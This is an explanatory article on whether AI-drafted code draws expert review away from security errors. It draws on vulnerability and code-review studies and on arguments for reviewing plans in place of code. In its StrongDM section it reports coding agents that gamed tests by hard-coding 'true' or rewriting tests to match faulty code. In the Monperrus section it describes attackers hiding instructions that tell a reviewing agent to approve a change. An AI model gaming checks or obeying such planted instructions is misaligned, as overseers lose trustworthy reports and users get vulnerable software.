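# Does AI drafting move expert attention away from where errors occur in security-critical software?

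## The question and the terms it needs

Security-critical software is software whose failure lets an attacker steal, alter or disable something important. Examples include login systems, cryptography, web browsers and smart contracts, which are programs that hold and pay out digital money. For most of the history of computing, people wrote this code by hand and colleagues read it before it went into use. On many teams now, an expert decides what the program should do and how its parts fit together. A coding agent, which is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises code over many steps, then produces the thousands of lines that implement the plan. The expert approves the plan and the structure but may never read most of the code.

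The worry about this arrangement is that dangerous errors will collect in the detailed logic that no expert reads.

AI writes a large share of the code at some large companies. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the Google Cloud (2026) conference in April that nearly 75% of the company's new code was "AI generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. The share was 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). A week later, in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) told investors that Google's engineers were "orchestrating fully autonomous digital task forces". According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it accepted as of May 2026.

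Both companies sell AI coding tools, and neither figure separates security-critical code from the rest. The word "approved" is also ambiguous, because an engineer might approve a change after reading every line, trying the program out, or skimming a summary that the agent wrote.

Nobody has a comparable figure for the whole industry. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) sets Google's number beside surveys by two software companies, Sonar and New Relic, and warns against averaging them. Sonar asked individuals what share of their 2025 code AI had "generated or significantly assisted", and the average answer was 42%. New Relic asked managers to estimate AI's share of their organisations' weekly output, and 67% of them chose the range from 51% to 75%. The surveys asked different people to estimate different things, and "significantly assisted" could cover code that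 a person mostly wrote.

### How code review works

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change to a program before the project accepts it. Programmers keep the code of a large program in a shared store with a history of every change. Someone who wants to change the program edits a separate copy and then submits a pull request, a proposed set of code changes. The reviewer usually sees it as a diff, which marks the lines the author removed or added and shows a little of the surrounding code. The reviewer can comment, ask for revisions or approve. After approval, somebody merges the change into the program.

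A diff is a good format for spotting a bad line but a poor one for spotting a missing line, such as a safety check, because it doesn't show code that nobody wrote.

Code review grew out of a stricter method, formal inspection, which Michael Fagan of IBM published in 1976. It used a moderator, a reader, a recorder and checklists. In *Party of One for Code Review!*, the programmer Kent Beck recalls that hardly anyone followed it because it was so tedious. Programmers kept Fagan's main insight, that other people see problems the author cannot, and dropped the formality. Beck gives four usual reasons for the looser practice: spreading knowledge through the team, catching bugs, keeping shared ownership of the code, and keeping its style consistent. Only the second is about errors, so review time includes work other than looking for security holes, which complicates using that time to measure attention.

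Beck also admits that before AI he approved changes he did not understand because he lacked time. Such approvals usually carry the comment "LGTM", for "looks good to me". When he wrote this, his newsletter was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer and would benefit from the view that human review was already failing. Still, he is admitting to his own habits, and this matters for the comparison because an expert who skips AI-written code might only have skimmed a colleague's.

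AI drafting also makes review harder to define. Beck, who works alone with a coding agent, considers himself the author of what it produces, so he cannot also be its reviewer. Another team might treat the agent as the author and the person who prompted it as the reviewer. Project records can therefore list someone as the "author" of code they neither wrote nor read.

When an error gets past review and somebody later discovers that attackers could use it, it may be recorded using two public catalogues. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) lists known vulnerabilities in particular products. Each entry has a number and briefly describes the product and the danger. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists types of weakness, such as "missing authorization". Researchers rely heavily on both because they have nothing better. But CVE includes only vulnerabilities that somebody has found and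 reported, and a typical entry doesn't say who reviewed the code or what they were looking at.

### Three kinds of error in one login system

For example, a bank's plan for logging in to its website might have three parts. Customers enter a password and then a six-digit code from their phone. A customer who forgets the password gets an email with a link that works once and expires after 15 minutes. Helpdesk staff can also reset the password of a customer who calls.

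A *design flaw* is an error in a system's plan, so code that follows the plan correctly will reproduce it. Suppose the plan is for the helpdesk to accept a date of birth as proof of a caller's identity. Dates of birth are easy to find, so a stranger could take over an account with one phone call. An expert could find this flaw without opening the code, by reading the plan and considering how an attacker would exploit it.

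An *implementation logic error* is code that runs but omits, misorders or miscalculates something the design requires, even though the design itself is fine. The code might change the password when a customer clicks the emailed link but never mark the link as used, so anyone who later gets into the mailbox can use it again. It might open the account before asking for the six-digit code. Or it might store the link's lifetime as 900, meaning seconds, while another part of the program reads the number as minutes, so the link lasts 15 hours instead of 15 minutes. Customers notice none of these errors, and a simple test (ask for a link, click it, choose a new password) succeeds. To find the error, a reader has to know what the design requires and follow the code, perhaps through several files, closely enough to see that it does something else.

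A *local coding error* is a mistake visible within a few lines. The login page might paste whatever a visitor types in the name box straight into a command to the bank's database. A visitor can then type part of a command instead of a name and extract the database's contents. Or the program might copy the name into memory with room for 64 characters without checking its length, so that a longer name would overwrite adjacent memory. A reader who knows the pattern can recognise either mistake without knowing the bank's plan. Static analysis, the automated inspection of code without running it, can also look for such patterns.

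Implementation logic errors and local coding errors both occur in what this reference calls the low-level logic, and the worry about AI drafting covers both. A person or a tool might find the two in quite different ways, and grouping them together hides that difference.

The boundaries between kinds of error are less firm than the definitions suggest. Suppose a program never checks that people using the helpdesk's password-reset page work for the helpdesk, so any logged-in customer who finds the page's address can change anybody's password. It is hard to say which kind of error this missing permission check is.

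When a function fails to check whether a user may open a page, the type of error depends on things outside the function, so the same faulty function may fall into any of three categories. If the plan never stated who may use the page, the gap is a design flaw. If the plan reserved the page for staff and the programmer left the check out, it is an implementation logic error. If every other sensitive function in the same file has a one-line "staff only" marker above it, a reader can see at a glance that this one lacks it, and could fairly call the gap a local coding error.

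The way a study classifies missing permission checks can change which type of error it finds most common. Suppose that, of 100 vulnerabilities, 20 are clearly design flaws, 20 are clearly implementation logic errors, 30 are clearly local coding errors, and the other 30 are missing permission checks. Counting the missing checks as design flaws makes design flaws 50% of the total. Counting them as implementation logic errors makes that category 50%, and counting them as local coding errors makes that category 60%. Two published studies that seem to contradict each other on where security errors lie may therefore disagree only about classification, so a reader has to check how each one treated missing permission checks before comparing their percentages.

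AI drafting probably makes it harder to sort design flaws from implementation logic errors. A person who gives a coding agent two sentences of instruction has written a very short plan that leaves out most things. On a strict reading, nearly every omission in the resulting code is then a design flaw, because the instructions did not include the missing piece. If the agent first expands the two sentences into a ten-page plan that restricts the reset page to staff, omitting that restriction from the code counts as an implementation logic error. The share of "design flaws" could therefore rise or fall with the length of people's instructions even if the software's security did not change.

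### The three claims inside the worry

The worry contains three separate claims:

1. Attention moves: when AI drafts the code, experts give less of their effort to the implementation.
2. The dangerous errors lie where attention no longer falls, in the low-level logic.
3. Nothing else catches them: tests, static analysis, AI reviewers and later audits let them through.

The worry is justified only if experts read AI-written code less closely than they used to read their colleagues' code, the worst errors are in the code rather than the design, and automated checks don't reliably stop the errors experts no longer look for. Engineers who recommend reviewing plans instead of code roughly disagree with the second condition. They believe the worst errors are in the design, so experts are right to shift their attention there.

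Each claim is also a matter of degree, and the degrees interact. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a project's low-level logic contains 100 dangerous errors, of which expert readers used to catch 40 and now catch 10. If automated checks stop 20 of the 30 errors that readers no longer catch, ten extra errors reach users. Any design flaws that the experts find with the time they have saved must be weighed against those ten. The net effect depends on how many of those particular 30 errors the automated checks catch. A tool with an excellent average record would help little if it mainly found errors that the experts still catch.

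The example also assumes that expert readers caught 40 of the errors, and that AI and human programmers make dangerous errors equally often. If the readers caught only five, there was little protection to lose. If an AI agent made far fewer dangerous errors than human programmers, the software might be safer even if nobody read the code. If it made more, the software could be less safe even if reviewers were as diligent as before.

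Code can get less attention from reviewers in two ways, and the first claim concerns only one of them. In a *shift of attention*, reviewers spend a smaller share of their effort on the implementation and a larger share on the design. In a *dilution of attention*, they spend less effort on every line because there is more code. If a team has *H* hours for review, spends a share *s* of them on the implementation and has *L* lines to review, the time per line is *sH/L*. A shift lowers *s*, while dilution occurs when *L* grows faster than *H*.

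If a team spends eight hours a week reviewing 1,000 new lines of code and two hours reviewing the design, each line gets about 29 seconds. Moving four hours from the code to the design is a shift in attention. Each line then gets about 14 seconds, and the design gets three times as much review time as before. If the team instead keeps its original split while coding agents quadruple the output, there is no shift, because the team still spends 80% of its time on the code. But each line gets only about 7 seconds, half as much as after the shift. The design still gets two hours, which probably have to cover more decisions, since four times the code tends to involve more of them. If both changes happen at once, each line gets less than 4 seconds.

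Shift and dilution also need different remedies. A team could correct a shift by asking its experts to go back to the code, but dilution leaves no spare experts to reassign, so the team needs more reviewers, less code or better tools. There is some reason to expect dilution, because lines merged per engineer per day at Anthropic were constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. Such a rise spreads attention more thinly unless review hours rise in proportion, but it is not evidence that anyone has turned from code to design.

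### What kind of evidence bears on which claim

The most direct evidence on whether attention moves comes from experiments that observe reviewers at work. Surveys are cheaper and cover more people, but they record what respondents believe about their own habits. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders that CodeRabbit paid for. Companies' work records do not depend on anyone's memory. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, draw on 300 million logged events from 718 firms, including code changes, task tickets and calendar entries. Such records can show how long a review took and how many comments it drew, but it is much harder to tell from them whether the reviewer spent that time thinking about the design or about a single line of code.

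Vulnerability records from before AI drafting provide a baseline for where human programmers make dangerous errors. Researchers can study AI's own errors in controlled laboratory tests by giving models programming tasks and looking for flaws in the results, though these programs are usually much smaller than a bank's. Records of AI-written changes in real projects are more realistic but messier, because it is often unclear which lines a person wrote.

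Testing the claim that nothing else catches the errors requires running automated checks on code with known flaws and measuring recall, the share of the real flaws that a reviewer or tool finds. Only detailed histories of single vulnerabilities can trace an error from the plan through the code and the review to its discovery. These histories are a biased sample, though, because people write them about the failures that became famous.

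## Where security errors lay, and what reviewers caught, before AI wrote code

A claim that AI drafting has weakened security review depends on how well review worked before. For human-written code, some researchers have classified the vulnerabilities that reached finished software, and others have studied what reviewers caught and missed.

### Where the errors were

Few people are qualified to design cryptographic libraries, which other programs use to encrypt data and verify identities. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) found that most vulnerabilities in these libraries were not mistakes in the cryptography. The paper examined 312 CVE entries, published from 2010 to 2020, for eight libraries written in C and C++. Of the entries with a recorded type, about 37% were memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not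 access. About 27% were cryptographic errors, such as the use of a broken algorithm. The rest included leaked information, unchecked input and faulty arithmetic. Among the most severe vulnerabilities, only 4% to 11% were cryptographic, depending on the version of the severity score.

The most famous of these vulnerabilities is Heartbleed, which became public in 2014 and let attackers read the private memory of servers that used the OpenSSL library. Up to 66% of websites were vulnerable at the time. The cause was a missing bounds check, a local coding error that an expert who read only the plan could not have found.

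These figures support the claim that dangerous errors lie in the low-level logic, but only for libraries written in C and C++. Those languages allow memory errors that most newer languages prevent, which is why Blessing and colleagues left out a well-known Java library. A bank's website written in Java would have a different mix of errors. The "cryptographic" category also differs from design flaws, because a programmer can implement a sound encryption scheme wrongly, and some of the information leaks may have come from the design. The share of design flaws in these libraries could therefore be higher or lower than 27%.

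In the same data, about one CVE entry appeared for every thousand lines of code added across four major versions of OpenSSL released between 2005 and 2015. That rate is a minimum, since it counts only the vulnerabilities that somebody found. When Google made its own version of OpenSSL, called BoringSSL, it removed about 70% of the code, which avoided 24 of 59 vulnerabilities that affected the original. More code therefore probably adds errors as well as leaving less attention for each part.

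Some security experts put much more weight on design. In 2014 the IEEE Computer Society, a professional association, founded a Center for Secure Design to draw attention to design flaws. Gary McGraw, a security author and chief technology officer of the software-security firm Cigital, said that "design flaws account for 50% of software security issues" in the society's press release, *IEEE Center for Secure Design* (2014). He gave no data for this figure, and in the same statement called the Center a chance to "gather real data".

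The 50% could still be right if "design flaw" is a broad enough category. *Avoiding the Top 10 Security Flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014), the Center's own guide, treats SQL injection, the database attack through a login page's name box, as the result of a design that mixes data with instructions. Many programmers would call the line of code that allows the attack a coding error. If it counts as a design flaw, McGraw's figure and the cryptographic-library figures may not conflict. But then McGraw's figure is a weak argument for reading plans instead of code, because few plans specify how each database command is put together.

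### What reviewers of Chromium OS caught and missed

Chromium OS is the open-source version of the operating system on Google's Chromebook laptops, and its rules require colleagues to review every change. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared Chromium OS reviews that caught a security flaw with reviews that missed one. This is a case-control study, a method from medicine in which researchers compare the histories of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't.

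To find flaws that reviewers caught, the researchers searched the comments on 404,878 reviews from 2011 to 2019 for 105 security-related words. Two of them then closely read the 1,337 most promising comments. They kept 516 reviews in which a reviewer had pointed out a flaw, the code did look vulnerable, and the programmer either admitted the mistake or changed the code. To find flaws that reviewers missed, the researchers took 239 security defects that the project had fixed later and traced the repaired lines back to the changes that introduced the defects. They found 374 reviews in which someone had approved a flawed change.

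The caught and missed flaws came from different records, and caught flaws were not paired with similar missed ones. The size of each group depends on how the records were searched, so the counts of 516 caught and 374 missed do not mean that reviewers caught 58% of all security flaws. The percentages below are shares of this collection, useful for comparing one type of flaw with another. They exclude two small types with ten reviews each.

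| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught one | Reviews that missed one | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Failing to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 | 95% |
| Poor coordination between parallel tasks | 109 | 13 | 89% |
| Race condition (parallel tasks interfering with each other) | 73 | 10 | 88% |
| Incorrect calculation, such as a buffer size | 65 | 17 | 79% |
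| Mishandling an exceptional condition | 58 | 22 | 73% |
| Going outside the bounds of a memory buffer | 42 | 16 | 72% |
| Exposing a resource to the wrong party | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 | 12% |
| Failing to check input | 9 | 72 | 11% |
| Converting data to the wrong type | 1 | 16 | 6% |
| Using a resource after releasing it | 3 | 62 | 5% |
| Failing to verify that data are authentic | 0 | 13 | 0% |

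Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tended to catch flaws they could recognise from a few lines of context, such as a wrong buffer size, and to miss flaws that required running the program or understanding much more of it. For example, reviewers caught 71 errors in which a function allocated memory and never released it, and missed 4. That omission is usually visible within the function. They caught 3 errors in which one part of the program released memory that another part was still using, and missed 62, because a reviewer has to know about both parts to spot the problem. The cryptographic-library study counts both kinds of error under memory safety, so a high share of memory errors doesn't by itself indicate whether reviewers would have caught them.

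The explanation fits race conditions less well. Spotting one often requires thinking about what several parts of the program are doing at the same moment, yet reviewers caught most of the race conditions in the collection. The paper suggests that the Chromium OS programmers were good at this kind of code.

The search method may also have exaggerated the contrast. The word list includes "race", "deadlock", "leak" and "strcpy" (a C function known to be dangerous), but nothing like "validate" or "sanitise". A reviewer could catch an input error by asking "what if this number is negative?" without using any of the 105 words. The authors acknowledge that their list could miss some catches but don't expect this to affect their results. It seems likely to affect the comparison between types.

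The caught flaws may also have been less serious. An objection to a dangerous function counts as a catch even if no attacker could have exploited the function, while every flaw in the missed group was serious enough for somebody to report and fix as a security problem. This may be why the table contains no missed dangerous functions. The missed group also probably leaves out flaws that nobody had found by the time of the study. In the three cryptographic libraries with usable records, the median vulnerability remained exploitable for more than four years. Race conditions may be especially common among these undiscovered flaws because they can be hard to reproduce.

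Even so, the gaps are large. The true shares of input errors and buffer errors could be equal only if the search missed a great many comments about input.

The study also examined which features of a review were associated with catching or missing a flaw. Given one review of each kind at random, its statistical model correctly identified which was which about 91% of the time. The most informative feature was the number of directories, or folders of code, that the change touched. Each additional directory lowered the estimated odds of a catch by about a quarter. The odds of catching a flaw were 4.55 times as high in a bug fix as in any other change, perhaps because reviewers are more careful with code that has already failed. Flaws were caught more often in longer reviews, and missed more often in files that had a long history of changes or drew many comments. The number of reviewers made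 no significant difference.

Reviewers who had done more reviews on the project overall were more likely to miss a flaw, and the authors suggest fatigue or haste as possible reasons. But reviewers who had done a larger share of the earlier reviews of the same file were more likely to catch one. If familiarity with the file helped them, experts who stop reading code will not only miss the errors in it now but also be worse at reviewing it when they come back to it.

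All of these findings come from one project, and the associations don't prove causes. For example, a change that touches many directories may contain flaws that are harder to see for reasons unrelated to the number of directories.

### What happened after a reviewer spoke up

*Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) studied four projects from two other communities, OpenStack and Qt. OpenStack is software for running cloud computing services, and Qt is a toolkit for building programs with windows and buttons. Of 432,585 review comments from 2017 to 2022, 614 identified a security defect, or about one in 700. Reviewers wrote 539 of these, and the programmers whose code was under review wrote the rest. Of the defects reviewers raised, 39.0% were race conditions, 22.8% possible crashes and 10.9% resource leaks. Improper access made up 5.8%, and nobody raised any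 cases of SQL injection.

This looks like weak confirmation of the Chromium OS results. Yu and colleagues adapted their search words from that study, so any bias in those words probably carried over. They also counted only the problems reviewers raised, so their counts don't show how much reviewers missed. OpenStack and Qt mostly serve as foundations for other programs and may contain few SQL injection flaws for reviewers to find. Yu and colleagues note that an earlier study of the Chromium web browser, which constantly handles input from users and websites, found that reviewers often raised cross-site scripting, an attack that plants hostile code in a web page.

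The study also found that programmers often didn't fix the flaws reviewers noticed. They resolved 65.9% of the defects that reviewers raised and left 29.9% unresolved, and the outcome of the rest was unclear. "Resolved" includes cases where the programmer abandoned the whole change. Programmers resolved 81.3% of defects when the reviewer proposed a specific fix, compared with 59.5% when the reviewer only pointed out the problem. Somebody gave a reason in 97 of the unresolved cases, most commonly that the defect was not worth fixing at the time (44 cases), followed by disagreement about whether there was a problem or what to do about it (33 cases). Some of these decisions may have been sensible, but counting every comment as a catch overstates how much protection review provided.

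### Uneven attention

Mined records cannot show how many flaws a reviewer had a chance to find. Experimenters can control that number by planting flaws, and their results suggest that human reviewers missed many of them even in short, simple programs.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them working in software, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program for managing employees' holidays. The participants did not know the study was about security. For 80 of them, the code contained a textbook SQL injection flaw, and 52 (65%) found it. For the other 66, the code accepted a number without checking its limits, so a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative one. Only 14 (21%) found that flaw. Both flaws come from trusting input, and the researchers designed the change so that reviewers could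 see everything they needed. The difference was that most programmers have seen SQL injection before, but reviewers had to think of the negative-number attack themselves.

The researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative-number flaw did. Lack of attention therefore explains part of the failure, and a larger part for the familiar SQL injection than for the unfamiliar negative-number flaw.

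A later experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), tested whether a simple instruction could direct reviewers' attention to security from the start. In it, 150 people reviewed the code for a registration page with two planted vulnerabilities. The code wrote users' passwords and email addresses to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Among the 33 reviewers who received no special instructions, 3% found the logging flaw and 21% found the MD5 flaw. Among the 41 who were asked to look for security problems, 46% found the logging flaw and 61% found the MD5 flaw. *Less is More* describes this as an eightfold increase, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The share of reviewers who found the MD5 flaw was about three times as large with the instruction.

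Neither of the two groups that also received a checklist did significantly better than the people who had only been asked to think about security. One group's checklist had 22 security questions, and the other's had seven questions chosen to fit the code, including ones that pointed to the planted flaws. Some participants didn't know that MD5 was unsafe, so a question about it could not help them much unless they looked it up.

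One reviewer without instructions explained missing the password leak by saying he had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". This is a single remark, but it describes something close to what people now fear from AI drafting. It also complicates the idea that AI drafting shifts attention away from security errors, because this reviewer was already focused on structure when reading human-written code.

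Attention also depended on the order in which the review tool listed files, which in most tools is alphabetical. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 projects and found that files near the end of the list received fewer comments, even after accounting for the size of the changes and some other differences. In a follow-up experiment, 106 people reviewed five short files with one error planted in the first file and another in the last. For about half of them, those two files were swapped.

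One error was in a discount rule. Customers at levels 2 to 4 were supposed to get 10% off, but the code gave those at level 2 nothing. When this file came first, 61% of reviewers found the error, compared with 36% when it came last. The other error was a missing "break", an instruction that stops the program from running on into the next case. Reviewers found it 52% of the time in the first file and 43% in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. The discount error is an implementation logic error, which reviewers can find only by comparing the code with what it should do, whereas they can recognise a missing "break" from the code itself. Tired reviewers may plausibly get worse at making that comparison before they get worse at recognising slips, but one example of each is too few to establish this.

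Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, yet more than 70% believed that the position of the errors had not affected them. This is a reason to be careful with surveys in which engineers describe their own reviewing habits.

In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 pull requests. Their clearest result was that each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds of any particular file receiving a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, a file in a ten-file change has roughly half the odds of a comment that it would have in a two-file change. A file's position had a much smaller effect on bugs. Files in first position needed a later bug fix 56.7% of the time, and files in thirtieth position 61.5%. This measure is crude, since it counts a file as buggy if the message for its next change contained a word such as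 "fix" or "error", and by that standard more than half of all files were buggy. Comments are a doubtful measure of protection too, since files with more comments were no less likely to need a fix. The projects were still active at the time of data collection, so some of the more recent changes may have been written with AI.

### What reading less code would cost

None of these studies measured the share of dangerous errors that ordinary reviewers caught in real projects, which is the most important figure for a comparison with AI-drafted code. In the two security experiments, reviewers who were given no warning found between 3% and 65% of the planted flaws, depending on the flaw. The programs were short and written by strangers. Someone reviewing a colleague's work would know the project better but might have less time and hundreds more lines to read.

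There is better evidence about which errors people would miss more often if they stopped reading the code. Chromium OS reviewers were comparatively good at catching errors involving buffer sizes, unreleased resources and race conditions. A plan seldom contains enough detail to reveal these errors, so an expert who reviewed the plan instead of the code would stop catching them. But many of them are local coding errors, the kind static analysis is best suited to find, so the loss might be considerable only for teams without good tools.

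Reviewers reading the code missed most of the cases of unchecked input, faulty access control and use of released memory in the Chromium OS collection, so moving experts away from code review would lose less protection against these errors. Moving them to the design could even help with access control, if they used the time to write down who may do what. But it would do little to stop a programmer or an AI agent from then leaving out the check.

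The experiments also suggest that how reviewers are instructed matters, as well as whether they review code or design. Asking reviewers to look for security problems raised detection far more than a checklist did, and reviewers of AI-written code could be asked to do the same. A team that read only the sensitive parts of its code with that instruction might catch more than a team that read all of its code without it, though no study here tested this.

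A reviewer's approval of AI-written code that lacks a permission check is poor evidence that AI drafting caused the oversight, because Chromium OS reviewers approved dozens of access-control flaws in code from before 2020. To show that AI drafting has an effect, researchers would have to compare how often reviewers miss the same kind of flaw in human-written and AI-written code, or observe where reviewers look.

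## Arguments for reviewing design instead of code, and what engineers say they do

Some engineers accept that AI drafting takes experts away from the code and think this is an improvement. In *How to Kill the Code Review*, Ankit Jain predicts that code reviews "will die in 2026". He wants people to review specifications, plans and acceptance criteria (written conditions that the finished program has to meet) and to stop reading the code that agents produce from them. Jain heads Aviator, which sells tools to engineering teams that use AI, so his company would gain if teams took his advice. Martin Monperrus, an academic at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, reaches much the same conclusion in *The End of Code Review*. He presents no new data, but argues from earlier studies that coding agents can now do everything human reviewers do at lower cost.

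Jain and Monperrus both make exceptions that cover a lot of security-critical software. Jain would automatically flag any change to login logic or database structure for human review. Monperrus would keep human reviewers for high-risk changes and for "security-critical paths in regulated systems". A bank's login system would probably qualify under either rule. But somebody has to recognise which code is security-critical, and this is not always obvious. A rule that flags every file in the login folder would miss a staff-only page elsewhere in the program that never checks whether the visitor works for the bank.

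For everything else, they argue that people cannot read code as fast as AI writes it, that human judgement is most valuable before the code is written, and that machines can check the code against a written contract.

### Can people keep up?

Jain reports that teams with high AI adoption merge 98% more pull requests and that their review time is 91% higher, based on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. He doesn't name the source or define "review time". If it means the total hours that reviewers spend, then the time per pull request fell by only about 4%. Jain adds that changes are also getting larger, so the time per line has probably fallen by more, which would mean that reviewers spread their attention more thinly. If review time instead means the delay before approval, much of it may be waiting rather than reading. Under either definition, the figures don't indicate that reviewers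 turned from the code to the design.

Monperrus makes a stronger claim, that human review of AI-written code mostly gives the "appearance of assurance". He argues that reviewers approve a change when it looks right and the tests pass, because checking it properly would take too much effort. He cites a 2015 paper by Microsoft researchers, *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*. The Chromium OS reviewers' record partly counters this claim. They missed security flaws, but they also caught hundreds that a team would otherwise have to catch some other way.

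The premise also takes the amount of code as fixed, but a team could choose to merge less. That might be unreasonable to ask of people building an internal dashboard, but it is more reasonable for a cryptographic library, as Google's cut-down version of OpenSSL suggests.

### Is judgement worth most before the code exists?

Jain developed this premise in Aviator's *I said code review was dead. Here's what I got wrong*, a reply to his critics. He argues that code review is supposed to decide whether a change belongs in the product, but that by the time someone reads a 500-line diff, that decision has already been made by default. Monperrus similarly thinks teams should protect architecture through design documents and dedicated meetings, because reviewers of individual changes mostly comment on style and surface defects.

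This is a good argument about design flaws, such as the helpdesk's reliance on dates of birth, because correcting a sentence in a plan takes almost no effort.

The argument for reviewing design instead of code is weaker for implementation logic errors, because programmers and agents make many decisions while writing the code. A developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) said, "If you provide a high level plan, you get high level code". He gave the example of requesting a journey with a break on the way. The agent might add the stop to the route but never ask how long the traveller will stay. Other interviewees said that agents overlooked requirements an experienced programmer would take for granted. People often leave security requirements unstated.

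One of Jain's readers objected that writing a full specification in words is harder than writing the code. The reader said that mathematicians use symbols because the equivalent in words is tedious, and that ordinary words are ambiguous. Jain replied that a specification doesn't have to replace a programming language. It can be as short as the ticket a team would write anyway, and AI can help draft it.

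This deals with the complaint about effort but makes the ambiguity worse, because a shorter specification leaves more decisions to the agent, and those decisions then appear only in the code. For example, "A customer who forgets the password gets an email with a link" would be a normal ticket, but it doesn't specify whether the link works twice. A reviewer could notice the gap, but only by thinking of the attack unprompted, and most reviewers of the negative-number flaw failed to do that even when they had the code. Neither Jain nor Monperrus offers evidence that experts notice more omissions in a plan than in a program.

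### Can machines check the code against a contract?

Jain doesn't trust agents to follow instructions, and he proposes several imperfect checks, hoping one will catch what another misses. Several agents attempt the same task, and the team keeps the best result. Automated tests and rules reject code that breaks fixed requirements, such as a ban on passwords written into the program. People write the acceptance criteria. Each agent can change only the files its task requires. A second agent checks the first one's work, and a third may try to break it.

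Jain concedes the most common objection, that if one agent writes both the code and the tests, "you've just moved the problem". He therefore wants the criteria to come from the specification and to be set before the code is written.

The experience of a team at the software company StrongDM suggests that the objection is serious. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, Justin McCarthy (2026), the company's chief technology officer, says the team's rules forbid people to write or review code. Early on, the team's agents took shortcuts to pass the tests. An agent could make a function always return "true", which satisfies a narrow test without doing the job, or, if it had access to the tests, rewrite them to match faulty code. The team responded with "scenarios", which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often kept them outside the code. It also built imitations of services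 such as Slack and Google Drive so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. A language model then estimates what fraction of the runs would satisfy the user.

That is a sensible defence against agents that cheat on tests, but user satisfaction is a poor measure of security. Customers would be satisfied with a password-reset link that works twice, and the scenarios would expose the flaw only if somebody had already thought of the attack. McCarthy doesn't report how many security flaws the method caught or missed.

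Jain's trial has a similar limit. His team spent two days writing and reviewing a specification with 65 acceptance criteria, and an agent then produced about 6,000 lines of code. A second agent checked the code against the criteria in six minutes and found that it met 60, failed four and partly met one. Jain says reviewing the specification also caught problems that would otherwise have meant starting again. But he doesn't say how many failures the second agent missed, and the check could not find errors that the criteria didn't cover.

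Monperrus relies more on agents as reviewers, but his evidence for them is indirect. He cites their scores on SWE-bench, which tests how well agents repair reported problems in real Python programs. An agent can do well at this without being good at finding an unreported vulnerability. He says future research should compare how well agents and human reviewers find defects, and admits that without this comparison, claims that agents are better rest on "proxy evidence". This is a large concession, because his first premise is that agents already meet every goal of review. The agents available in late 2026 are much more capable than the ones he cites, so he may well prove right about many kinds of defect.

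Monperrus also raises two problems specific to security. An agent may overlook the kinds of mistake it tends to make itself, so he recommends reviewers built on different models. An attacker could also submit a change with hidden instructions for the reviewing agent to approve it. He says nobody has a complete defence against this.

Another objection concerns responsibility. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) discusses the StrongDM team and points out that existing legal frameworks assume somebody looked at the work. Monperrus answers that automated tests already block releases without a named person responsible for each verdict. Jain agrees that accountability is unresolved but thinks it is unfair and unsustainable to blame whoever prompted the agent. The dispute is mostly about who should be held responsible for a failure, but it also affects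 attention, because people who expect to be blamed for an error have a reason to look for it.

### Why reviewers might stop paying attention

A team that rejects all these arguments and keeps its human reviewers may still find those reviewers reading less carefully. Psychologists predicted this sort of inattention long before coding agents existed. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) discusses the operators of industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching something that rarely goes wrong, and operators who seldom do the work by hand lose the skill they need to take over. The essay drew on other researchers' findings, not a new experiment.

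Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed later experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). In a typical one, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Volunteers missed more of the system's failures when other tasks competed for their attention, and when the system had been consistently reliable. Both experts and beginners missed failures, and practice alone did not eliminate the problem. Other experiments tested whether people followed incorrect advice from an automated system.

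In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Diomidis Spinellis applies this research to code. He expects reviewers to accept an agent's wrong additions, such as a duplicated routine, and to overlook what the agent left out, such as a missing test. Overlooked omissions are especially worrying for security because diffs already make missing checks hard to notice.

Spinellis adds two reasons specific to programming. First, programmers who changed unfamiliar code by hand had to understand it, or the change would fail. When an agent makes the change and the tests pass, the reviewer doesn't have to understand the code, and nothing reveals it if they don't. Studies have found that people overestimate how well they can explain how everyday devices work, and he suspects the same is true of software. Second, language models produce code that looks plausible even when it is wrong, whereas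 a colleague's mistake may look odd enough to attract attention.

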